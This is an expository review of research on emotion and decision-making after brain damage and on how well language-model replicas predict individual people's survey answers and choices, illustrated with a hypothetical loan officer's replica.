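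Two years later the group measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after winning or losing. Only the healthy players also began to react before they took a card, and they reacted more strongly when they were about to choose a bad deck. Bechara's group interpreted these reactions before the choice as the somatic markers.

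In a third experiment, the researchers paused the game every ten cards to ask players what they understood. Healthy players started to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and about 30% never could explain it clearly but still played normally. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. These patients' mistakes were systematic, so an equation fitted to their choices would have reproduced their preference for the bad decks.

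### Other explanations of the card game

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had volunteered. The Iowa researchers had asked broad questions, such as what the player knew about what was going on. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students these original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck and estimated what it would earn. Both groups played about equally well. When students given the detailed questionnaire chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choice, and they reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it. The skin reactions may therefore have resulted from knowing which decks were bad. Maia and McClelland accept that people can know this without using it when they choose.

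Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this experiment had included neither patients nor skin measurements. They also argued that their hypothesis requires emotion to assist reasoning, whether consciously or not. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, and it makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from its rivals.

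A more damaging criticism concerns the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 nine times before its first loss, so the bad decks look best at the start and players have to abandon a habit that has been paying off. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients could say that the rule for winning points had changed, but they went on following the old one. Maia and McClelland conclude that the patients have trouble adapting their behaviour to new circumstances, even when they know they should. This also explains why three patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad. The patients who had the most trouble adapting also had the most trouble in daily life.

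Dunn and colleagues review further evidence that the body's reactions may not be needed to do well at the card game. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops many of the body's automatic responses, did better at it than healthy people. People whose spinal cord injuries blocked signals from much of the body did no worse than others. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that other bodily signals remained, or that the brain simulated the missing ones. Dunn and colleagues object that these two answers make the hypothesis almost impossible to refute. They do find reasonable support for the claim that the brain areas Damasio identified are involved in decisions. So EVR's case still counts against the idea that intelligence is enough for good decisions, but the card game results don't establish that missing feelings ruined his decisions.

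### A gamble in which fear costs money

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) looked for a situation in which such patients would do better than other people. They gave each participant $20 in play money, to be exchanged for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The bet returned $1.25 on average (0.5 × $2.50), so someone who wanted as much money as possible should have bet every time. Someone who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

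Fifteen participants had damage in areas involved in emotion: three in the amygdala, four in the right insular or somatosensory cortex, and eight in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area damaged in EVR. The other participants were 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
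| Rounds in which they bet | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Bets after losing the previous round | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Bets after winning the previous round | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The earnings exaggerate the difference. Each bet adds 25 cents on average, so the expected final amount is

$20 + $0.25 × number of bets

This gives about $24.19 for the patients with damage to emotion areas, $22.88 for the healthy participants and $23.04 for the other patients. The first group's expected advantage over the healthy participants was about $1.30, and the rest of the $2.90 gap was luck with the coin. The other patients were unlucky, since they bet more often than the healthy participants but finished with less. Because luck affected earnings, how often people bet is better evidence than what they earned.

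The healthy participants bet about as often as the patients at the start and then became more cautious, so a stable preference for a certain dollar doesn't explain their behaviour well. They were especially reluctant to bet after a loss, although one coin toss doesn't affect the next. Their reaction resembles the loan officer's habit of refusing more people after a default, in the version where the default has no bearing on the next applicant.

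But the experiment included no bad bets. Always betting would have done better on average than any of the groups, and it requires no judgment. Shiv and colleagues' patients may have recognised a good gamble or been willing to take almost any gamble. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because all 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task.

### Unfair offers

If these patients calmly calculated their own gain, they should accept even very low offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Accepting $1 out of $10 therefore earns more than rejecting it, but many people turn down such offers because they resent being treated unfairly.

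In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had seven patients respond to offers from 22 proposers, each dividing $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 or $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel argue that the damage had impaired the patients' ability to regulate emotion, so anger at an unfair offer had more influence on their decisions. Such patients can be emotionally flat in some respects and quick to anger in others, so it is misleading to describe them as people without emotions.

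Moral dilemmas complicate this explanation. In another study, similar patients judged whether it would be right to push a man into the path of a trolley to save several other people. They tended to approve, which seems to fit a lack of emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the ultimatum game result suggests more emotion and the dilemma result less, so neither change can explain both. The results may differ because the ultimatum game players could gain or lose real money, while the patients judging the dilemmas only had to say what ought to be done.

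Whether the patients were "irrational", as the title of Koenigs and Tranel's study describes them, depends on what they wanted. A player who is willing to give up $2 to punish greed makes no mistake by rejecting a $2 offer.

### When a loss is worth reacting to

Whether a dulled reaction helps depends largely on whether the reaction would have been informative. In the coin game, a loss gives no information about the next round, so a person who ignores it does better. In the Iowa card game, losses are the main clue to which decks are bad, and a person who doesn't act on them keeps losing. Shiv and colleagues also suggest that different processes in the brain may handle the two kinds of decision, since their participants knew the odds and players in the card game had to discover them.

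Damasio tells of a patient who drove safely across an icy road where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. Fear would not have helped him, because he already knew not to brake. *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, an editorial, describes a trading simulation by Hinvest and colleagues in which emotional reactions neither helped nor hurt overall performance, because their effect depended on what the market was doing. Loewenstein told *Discover* that the stock market pays people for taking risks, but that in other situations the same fearlessness can lead them to lose their jobs and families.

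The loan officer's fear after a default may carry useful information. A builder should check the bank's records for how often one default is followed by others among similar borrowers before treating her caution as noise.

### Whether he was still the same man

EVR's divorces and lost jobs show that his relationships broke down, but not that anyone thought he had become somebody else. Clinicians described a profound change in his personality, but that is not the same as a wife or child saying he was no longer the same man. The most famous remark of that kind is about Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. John Harlow, the doctor who treated him, wrote twenty years later that Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage". This testimony is second-hand and does not come from family, and the historian Malcolm Macmillan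 has disputed Damasio's account of the case.

Gage's friends presumably meant that his character had changed, not that he was literally a different man. A replica of the loan officer that grants the loans she would grant preserves her conduct at work, whereas EVR did not keep his. Her colleagues might still miss the sympathy she shows to applicants who have been bankrupt.

A patient's own opinion may not show how much he has changed. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) includes a man, MJ, who had rare damage on both sides of this brain area. Its title suggests that such damage can make people more rational, yet MJ had developed personality disturbances. He came to the clinic at someone else's urging, so he may not have thought anything was wrong. If so, someone whose emotions have changed could sincerely approve of his new self even though his former self would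 have objected.

### Losing emotions and never having had them

These studies are small because damage confined to the relevant areas is rare. The three Iowa experiments each tested six or seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Shiv and colleagues drew their patients from the same university's registry and had described them in earlier work, so the good and bad results don't come from independent samples. Their patient group also combined three kinds of damage, and only four people had damage to the insular or somatosensory cortex.

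Brain damage also affects more than emotion. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) links this one area to thinking and social behaviour as well. Two of the patients in the coin game had severe memory loss, although leaving them out didn't change the results. Dunn and colleagues discuss a patient, RMB, who had largely normal emotional reactions but still did badly at the card game. So researchers can't attribute the difference between a patient and a healthy person to emotion alone.

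Unlike all these patients, a replica has not lost anything. EVR's brain had relied on emotion for 35 years when the tumour and the operation damaged it. The loan officer's replica has no emotions, but its builder fits it to decisions that her emotions shaped. Perhaps a frightening fraud early in her career taught her to distrust applicants who can't name their employer. The replica can learn from her past refusals to turn such applicants down, without being frightened itself. EVR's ruin is therefore poor evidence that the replica will mishandle familiar kinds of application.

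New circumstances are a greater risk. The patients kept choosing decks that had stopped paying, and a replica with fixed weights could similarly keep approving applicants after events had alarmed the officer. A tester could check for this by building the replica only from her decisions before such a change, then seeing whether it becomes more cautious when she does.

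## How closely language-model replicas match individuals

An equation with fixed weights responds only to the cues its analyst chose. A language-model replica can respond to any case described in words, including one unlike anything in the person's record, so it might cope better when circumstances change. But it always produces an answer, which may reflect the base model more than the person. Since 2023, researchers have tested such replicas against the people they copy. In the most useful tests, they also measured how well the model did without the person's record.

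### A philosopher and a thousand interviews

In one of the earliest tests, Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and David Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings to create DigiDan. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had 25 experts on his work try to pick out his answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

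The model imitated Dennett well, but that is weak evidence that it reproduced his views. An answer can sound like Dennett without being the one he would give, and when the model's four answers to a question conflicted, at most one could have been his view. Dennett had also published on such questions for decades, which hardly anyone else has.

Park and colleagues tested prediction directly, using agents built from transcripts of an AI's interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents took the social survey, a personality questionnaire and other tests. Their normalised accuracy on the social survey was 0.85 in 2024.

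Some of the survey questions were close to what the interviewer had asked. If a woman has told the interviewer that she distrusts the police, predicting that she will say so again in a survey barely tests the agent. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the 2026 version of the study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), therefore dropped 27 such questions. The figure fell only to 0.83, although using a newer model may have offset part of the drop. The paper also compared agents built from different kinds of record.

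| What the agent received | Social survey (normalised accuracy) | Personality (normalised correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Survey and personality answers | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Agents given only four facts about a person scored 0.74 on the survey. The interview added 0.09, or about ten more correct answers per 150 questions. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the agents still scored 0.79, so most of the two-hour conversation added little. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries barely changed the survey score (0.84) but lowered the personality figure to 0.70. The way people talk may therefore reveal something about their personality that a list of facts leaves out.

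The agents were worse at predicting what people did with money. Each participant made five decisions in economic games played for real money, such as how much of a sum to share with another player. The normalised correlation was 0.66 for agents built from interviews, 0.49 for those built from both interviews and survey answers, and 0.38 for those built from survey answers alone. The individual figures behind these averages vary widely, with standard deviations of nearly 3, presumably because each depends on just five decisions. The three kinds of agent did not differ clearly in the average size of their errors. The games are the more relevant test for a replica like the loan officer's, which has to make decisions rather than report opinions, but five decisions per person are too few to show whether an agent matches a particular individual.

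### The mega-study

In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building replicas of 2,058 Americans. Each person answered 500 questions over four rounds. Most of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and whether the person would buy certain products at certain prices. Replicas built from these answers were 72% accurate at predicting answers that Toubia's group had held back, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice.

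*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) pointed out several weaknesses in that first test. Toubia's group had not checked how well the model would do with demographic facts alone. The replicas had reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Because the test used well-known surveys and experiments, their results could have been in the base model's training data.

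Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, then ran a much harder test. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and registered 164 outcomes in advance, on topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and political donors. 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each person's replica was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's earlier answers, and it answered the same questions under the same experimental conditions. As before, accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had replicas that gave higher answers.

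| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.119 over random answers, but the base model achieved 0.105 of that gain without any information about the person. Facts such as age, income and political party added 0.012. The other 480 or so answers added only 0.002, which could be due to chance. Overall, the replicas were 75% accurate with the full record and would be 73% accurate without any of it.

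The replicas do better when measured by correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly higher with the full record. It is above zero even without personal data because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version. Still, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

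The replicas' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so a researcher could estimate the human average about as well by asking ten people.

### How ranking can improve when accuracy does not

The full record improved correlation but not accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate, from 1 to 7, how little control they feel.

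| | Person's answer | Replica with demographics only | Replica with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Every replica in the table is wrong by one point, so both methods are equally accurate. But the replicas given only demographics give the two people the same answer, while the full replicas correctly rank the second person above the first. In the study's real data on this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

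How closely a replica needs to match a person depends on the task. A charity deciding which supporters to call first only needs to rank them correctly. A replica that approves loans must also be as strict as the officer it copies. If all the replicas err in the same direction, a bank could measure the error by comparing a few officers with their replicas, then adjust the rest. This would not correct errors specific to one officer's replica.

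### Two kinds of correlation

The average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found is much lower than the raw correlation of 0.78 that Park and colleagues found for personality, but the two studies calculated different things. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's group correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions, whereas Peng's group correlated the answers across people for each question.

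Suppose Maria and Tom each answer four questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a builder gives them both the same replica, which always returns the average answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Tom | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The replica of either | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Across the questions, the replica's answers correlate at 0.99 with Maria's and 0.95 with Tom's. The replica gives the same answer to any one question for every person, which Peng and colleagues count as a correlation of zero across people. It contains no information about Maria or Tom. Its correlations across questions are high only because both of them, like most people, agree with the first statement more than the last.

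This helps explain how Park and colleagues' agents could reach a normalised correlation of 0.61 on personality from four demographic facts. The interview raised that figure to 0.80, so this does not make their study wrong. But 0.78 reflects how well an agent predicts what people are generally like, as well as how well it has captured an individual. With only one person to test, a researcher could remove the general part by subtracting the average answer to each question before calculating the correlation. For the loan officer, this would mean checking whether the replica departs from her colleagues on the same files as she does, and in the same direction.

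### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the replicas' errors and described five. They had not preregistered hypotheses about these patterns, so the patterns are more tentative than the accuracy and correlation figures.

They call the most basic distortion insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the replicas differed from one another less than the people did. The replicas also stayed closer to the base model, which had no personal data, than to their originals. With every scale set to a width of 1, a full replica's answer was on average 0.175 away from the base model's and 0.252 away from the person's.

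This comparison is a little unfair to the replicas, because people are inconsistent. The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88), so even a perfect replica would not have had a distance of zero. We can't simply subtract this inconsistency from 0.252, because the questions were different.

Adding the record changed the model's answers by 0.175 on average but brought them only 0.014 closer to the person's, from 0.266 away (1 minus 0.734) to 0.252. Some of the change was random, because the model ran at a setting that varies its answers, but much of the rest must have moved the answers in the wrong direction or too far in the right one.

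Stereotyping is part of the explanation. Full replicas were closer to replicas built from demographics alone (0.132) than to either the base model or the people. In a study of hidden fees, conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, and the replicas reproduced this difference but exaggerated liberals' support. A liberal who distrusts regulators would probably get a replica with typical liberal views, even if her record contained several hundred other answers.

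The replicas also copied some groups better than others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found that their agents had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than agents given only demographic facts. The two results are compatible, because a richer record of a person can narrow such gaps without closing them.

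A fourth distortion concerns opinions. The replicas' answers showed more belief that people are fair and trustworthy than their originals' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also showed more comfort with technology, with greater acceptance of hiring algorithms and less objection to targeted advertising as intrusive, and they reported less use of Netflix and TikTok. The replicas also gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans. Peng and colleagues call these ideological biases and suspect that they come from the base model. For the same reason, a replica of a suspicious loan officer might rate applicants as more trustworthy than she does, even though neither she nor the bank would have chosen this change.

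The last distortion, hyper-rationality, bears most directly on whether a replica is a different, optimised agent. The replicas showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges in the marketplace than their originals, and better intuition about numbers. Their choices of what to watch online were also more likely to take into account what the platform would recommend next. Nobody had instructed the replicas to improve on their originals. Their prompts even included the originals' cognitive test scores, but the replicas still did not reproduce the gaps in the originals' knowledge.

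Some of the results do not look like rationality, however. In one study, 1,003 people rated how likely they would be to share 16 entertaining headlines, half of them false. Earlier research had found that people share more selectively after being prompted to think about accuracy. The prompt had no clear effect on the people in the mega-study, but it made their replicas more selective. In another study, people tended to stay with a preselected option when the choice was about green energy but not when it was about organ donation. Their replicas did the opposite. Organ donation is the best-known example of this effect, so the replicas probably repeated a published result instead of predicting these participants. A replica that picks up a bias from textbooks is no more rational than a person who lacks that bias.

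Peng and colleagues conclude that it may be more realistic to think of such replicas as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" than as clones. They suggest the replicas may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies, which would make them trustees instead of delegates. But the mega-study measured how closely replicas resemble people, and a replica that has information about surcharges could still give a particular person bad advice.

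Users could allow for a replica's mistakes if they could guess where it was likely to make them. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and replicas. The group's average prediction matched the true effect, within the margin of error, in all five experiments for humans but in only two for replicas.

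### Other models and settings

Peng and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, when they repeated the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek, two versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a copy of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers. Centaur, the model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, did worse, possibly because the question format was unfamiliar or because the older model it was built on was weaker.

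Changing the settings did not help much either. Making GPT-4.1's answers as predictable as possible gave the best results, raising the average correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. Replacing the record with a summary a tenth as long left the results about the same.

The record may be part of the problem. To test this, Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike the replicas, it could learn from other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with answers from 650 people and everyone's full record, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The replicas did as well on correlation as XGBoost trained on about 180 people's answers, which is respectable for a model that had seen no answers to the question. By accuracy, they only matched XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers.

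So these 500 answers may not contain much about how someone will react to a new product or a strange headline. That would explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, because a more capable model cannot extract missing information. The mega-study therefore does not show a limit on what a replica could do with a better record. The checks with these models also cannot rule out that stronger successors would use the same record better.

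General progress in AI may not be enough to make replicas faithful. Using a large collection of behavioural experiments, Binz and colleagues (2026), the group behind Centaur, found that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes models less like people (cited in Kinzinger and Hartmann). Telling an ordinary chat model whom to imitate also did not improve its predictions of individuals in those experiments. Developers want an assistant to be knowledgeable and sensible even when its user is not, but a faithful replica needs to share the person's gaps in knowledge and judgement.

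### A test on a household panel

The most encouraging results come from Kinzinger and Hartmann's replicas of 500 participants in the German household panel. They randomly split the panel's questions into 728 for building the replicas and 183 for testing them, and added 38 basic facts about each person. They used three models that anyone can download, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, because the data licence didn't allow them to send the data to the leading commercial models.

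Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. That is three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found using the same kind of measure. When Kinzinger and Hartmann ran Qwen 3 without any personal data, in one of its simpler configurations, its accuracy was about 0.65, compared with 0.762 with the full record. Personal data thus added about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study.

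Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the test questions by how accurately the model answered them without personal data. Giving the model the full record instead of just the basic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Easy questions are mostly those to which a person gives the usual answer, which a model can predict without a record, so a replica is most useful when the person's answer is unusual.

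With the full record, every model was more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary of them. For example, one participant was asked whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, and chose the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all". The summary included only that she does not react with annoyance, which would also fit a milder answer. Having the models reason at length before answering improved how two of the three ranked people, but hardly changed accuracy.

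Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel contains more information about individuals than Twin-2K-500 does. That may be so, but their test was also easier, because its questions came from the same survey as the record and mostly concerned life circumstances such as migration, housing, work and income. Only about seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates, but facts about circumstances still tend to imply one another. A model told that a man is retired and owns his house can predict a good deal about his income and rent without any information about how he makes decisions.

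This test reproduces some of the mega-study's findings but not others. The base model still supplied most of the accuracy, and a longer record still improved the ranking of people much more than it improved accuracy. Insufficient individuation, where replicas are too alike, appeared only in Gemma 4, whose answers varied 0.88 times as much as people's did. The ratio was 0.99 for Qwen 3 and 1.07 for Ministral 3, so the problem is not inevitable. Ministral 3 was nevertheless the least accurate of the three, which shows that the right amount of variation does not guarantee fidelity. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test for ideological bias, and questions about rent and employment give a replica little opportunity to be too rational.

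The findings of the three large studies differ most on how much a detailed record adds to basic demographic facts. It added a good deal for Park and colleagues and for Kinzinger and Hartmann, but almost nothing for Peng and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the test questions resembled the record more closely in the first two studies. An interview about someone's life and opinions is relevant to a survey of social attitudes, as one part of a household survey is to another, but personality tests have little bearing on a question about digital certificates for luxury handbags. The studies also differ in their models, scoring and participants, so this explanation needs to be tested directly by having the same replicas answer both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

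A bank could run such a test on the loan officer's replica. If it holds back some of her old files and compares the replica's decisions with hers, it will learn how closely the replica matches her on the kinds of loan she already makes. To find out whether the replica would also match her on a new kind of loan, the bank has to give both of them applications for one.

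## Replicas that decide more rationally than the original

If a bank gives the officer and her replica applications for a new kind of loan, the replica may handle them more sensibly. The mega-study's replicas knew more than their originals and often chose more rationally, although nobody had asked them to. The bank would then want to know whether the replica shares the officer's views but avoids her mistakes, or has the base model's views instead.

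### Biases that disappear

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested replicas on 16 classic bias experiments. They used the Twin-2K-500 records to compare the replicas with the 2,058 people being replicated rather than with the original studies. The number of human effects the replicas reproduced depended on the base model. Gemma 4 replicas reproduced 5 of the 16, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b replicas reproduced 6 each, and replicas built on two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced 7 each. Replicas built on the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

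| Effect | What people tend to do | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | 6 of 6 |
| False consensus | Overestimate how many others share their opinion | 6 of 6 |
| Allais problem | Reverse their preference when two gambles lose a shared part | 3 of 6 |
| Framing | Take more risks when a problem describes the same outcomes as losses | 1 of 6 |
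| Sunk cost | Continue with something because they have already paid for it | 1 of 6 |
| Omission bias | Prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting | 1 of 6 |
| Probability matching | Spread their guesses in proportion to the odds | 0 of 6 |

Probability matching is the clearest case of an error that a replica removes. Suppose a lamp shines red 70% of the time and green otherwise, in random order, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess. A player who guesses red 70% of the time is right in

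0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of rounds, while one who always guesses red is right in 70%. Only 30% of the people in the dataset chose the option that maximises correct guesses, but replicas built on every model chose it. Someone who is guessing for money wants to be right, so most of the other 70% would presumably accept the correction once they saw the arithmetic. As predictions of what those people would do, the replicas' answers were still wrong.

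The anchoring results look similar but have a different cause. In these experiments, people consider an arbitrary number, which then pulls their estimate of something else towards it. When asked how many countries there are in Africa, replicas built on Qwen gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases, compared with 99.3% for Gemma and 93% for gpt-oss. An arbitrary number can't mislead someone who knows the answer, so these replicas may not have reasoned any better than their originals, many of whom probably didn't know it. On a second anchoring outcome, the same three models did reproduce the human effect. Likewise, a replica of the loan officer that has the default rate for every industry may pay less attention to the first figure an applicant mentions, but the bank could get the same benefit by giving the officer those rates.

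The sunk cost results don't look like rationality. A perfectly rational person ignores money that is already gone, so an experiment on such people would find no effect. Zhang and Ma found that past spending did influence the replicas' answers for five of the six models, but in the opposite direction from the human effect.

Omission bias is a harder case because it may not be an error. In the scenario that tests for it, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of replicas refused on five of the models (all except V4-Flash). Suppose a disease kills ten children in 10,000 and the vaccine kills five. If a mother refuses the vaccine because she misread the numbers, she has made a mistake. But she may understand them and believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a moral view that many philosophers have defended. In that case, a replica that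 accepts the vaccine on her behalf replaces her moral view with a different one.

The biases that replicas lose are not simply the ones a careful builder would remove. All six models kept the conjunction fallacy, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Five of them lost most of the reluctance to vaccinate, which may express a value. Zhang and Ma suggest that the conjunction fallacy survives because the story about the woman makes "feminist" a natural continuation of the text. They also suspect that post-training rewards sensible answers. To find out, they propose comparing models before and after post-training, and replacing real facts with invented ones that no model could have learned.

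V4-Flash's replicas reproduced 11 effects, which shows that language-model replicas do not always lose human biases. But they ranked only fourth of six in how accurately they copied individuals, behind replicas built on gpt-oss, which reproduced only 6 effects. The reason is that a bias of this kind usually describes a group. In 11 of the 16 experiments, each person saw only one version of the problem, so the results can't show which individuals the wording influenced. Replicas could reproduce the average effect perfectly and still give the bias to the wrong people. Across individuals, the correlation between the replicas' answers and their originals' was mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no higher than random answers could produce.

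### Coherent choices and someone else's preferences

Language models' choices already looked unusually coherent in 2023. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model, sets of 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two goods at changing prices. In each set, the goods were either two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They gave the same decisions to 347 Americans, split between different versions of the task.

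Their test of rationality asks whether any consistent set of preferences could explain all 25 decisions. Suppose meat costs 2 points and tomatoes cost 1, and a shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. When the prices are the other way round, she buys 20 of meat and 40 of tomatoes. Each basket costs 100 points when she buys it, but at those prices the other basket would have cost

20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80

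so each time she rejected a cheaper basket that she chose on the other occasion. A standard score measures how serious such contradictions are by asking how far the budgets would have to shrink before they disappeared. Hers is 0.80, because the contradiction disappears once she can spend only 80 points. A score of 1 means that there are no contradictions.

GPT-3.5's average consistency scores were between 0.997 and 0.999 on the four kinds of decision, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. But its choices implied different preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to their own payment, where 1 is complete selfishness and 0.5 gives a stranger's payment equal weight. People averaged 0.735 and the model 0.512. A typical person who let the model decide for her would have been slightly more consistent, but would have given away much more money than she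 wanted to.

Telling the model to decide as a woman, an elderly person or someone with only an elementary school education did not measurably change its preferences, but the people's preferences did vary with such characteristics. These short personas contain far less information than the record behind a modern replica, so the result doesn't carry over directly to such replicas, but it shows that coherence can come from giving everyone the same preferences.

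GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the question was worded. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, its consistency score for sharing money with a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698. The change made people less consistent too, but by less, so GPT-3.5 was more rational than people only with some wordings. A builder who wants to claim that a replica is more consistent than its original should first test it on reworded cases.

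### When a replica can stand in for someone

Whether a more rational replica still represents its original depends on what representing someone requires. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a formal answer for people who make a decision together. They start with the strictest standard, which they call a digital clone. In every situation, a clone must be exactly as likely as the person to say any given thing:

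P(statement | situation, clone) = P(statement | situation, person)

They regard this as stricter than necessary, because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant warned that rich people would leave if the tax was too severe. A model standing in for that participant made the same point in tidier words, and the group would lose nothing by the change.

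A good representative therefore has to preserve how good the result is on average, rather than the person's exact behaviour:

E[g(outcome) | person takes part] = E[g(outcome) | replica takes part]

E is the average over everything that could happen, and g scores how good an outcome is for each member of the group. The equation must hold for every decision procedure and every way of scoring outcomes the tester considers. If it doesn't hold exactly, the largest gap between the two sides measures how badly the replica represents the person.

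Both standards count the removal of noise as a departure from the original. Suppose the loan officer approves a certain type of file 90% of the time, and scores an approval at 10 and a refusal at 0. Her decisions average 9, while those of a replica that always approves such files average 10. The replica is not her clone, because it never refuses. It is not her representative in Jarrett and colleagues' sense either, because its average differs from hers, even though it is higher by her own scores.

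Replacing the equals sign with "at least as good as" would allow for improvement, but what a higher total means would then depend on who supplies the scores. If the officer supplies them and stands by them on reflection, a replica with a higher total has removed an error, but if the base model supplies them, a higher total shows only that the decisions fit the model's estimate of what is good for her.

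Jarrett and colleagues tested their standard on records of British volunteers who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each volunteer wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, and each volunteer criticised the draft before the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on the discussions of 1,828 people and used them to write criticisms on behalf of 462 others. When models without this fine-tuning wrote all of a group's criticisms, the final statement was noticeably less acceptable to the group. When the fine-tuned models wrote them, acceptability fell little or not at all.

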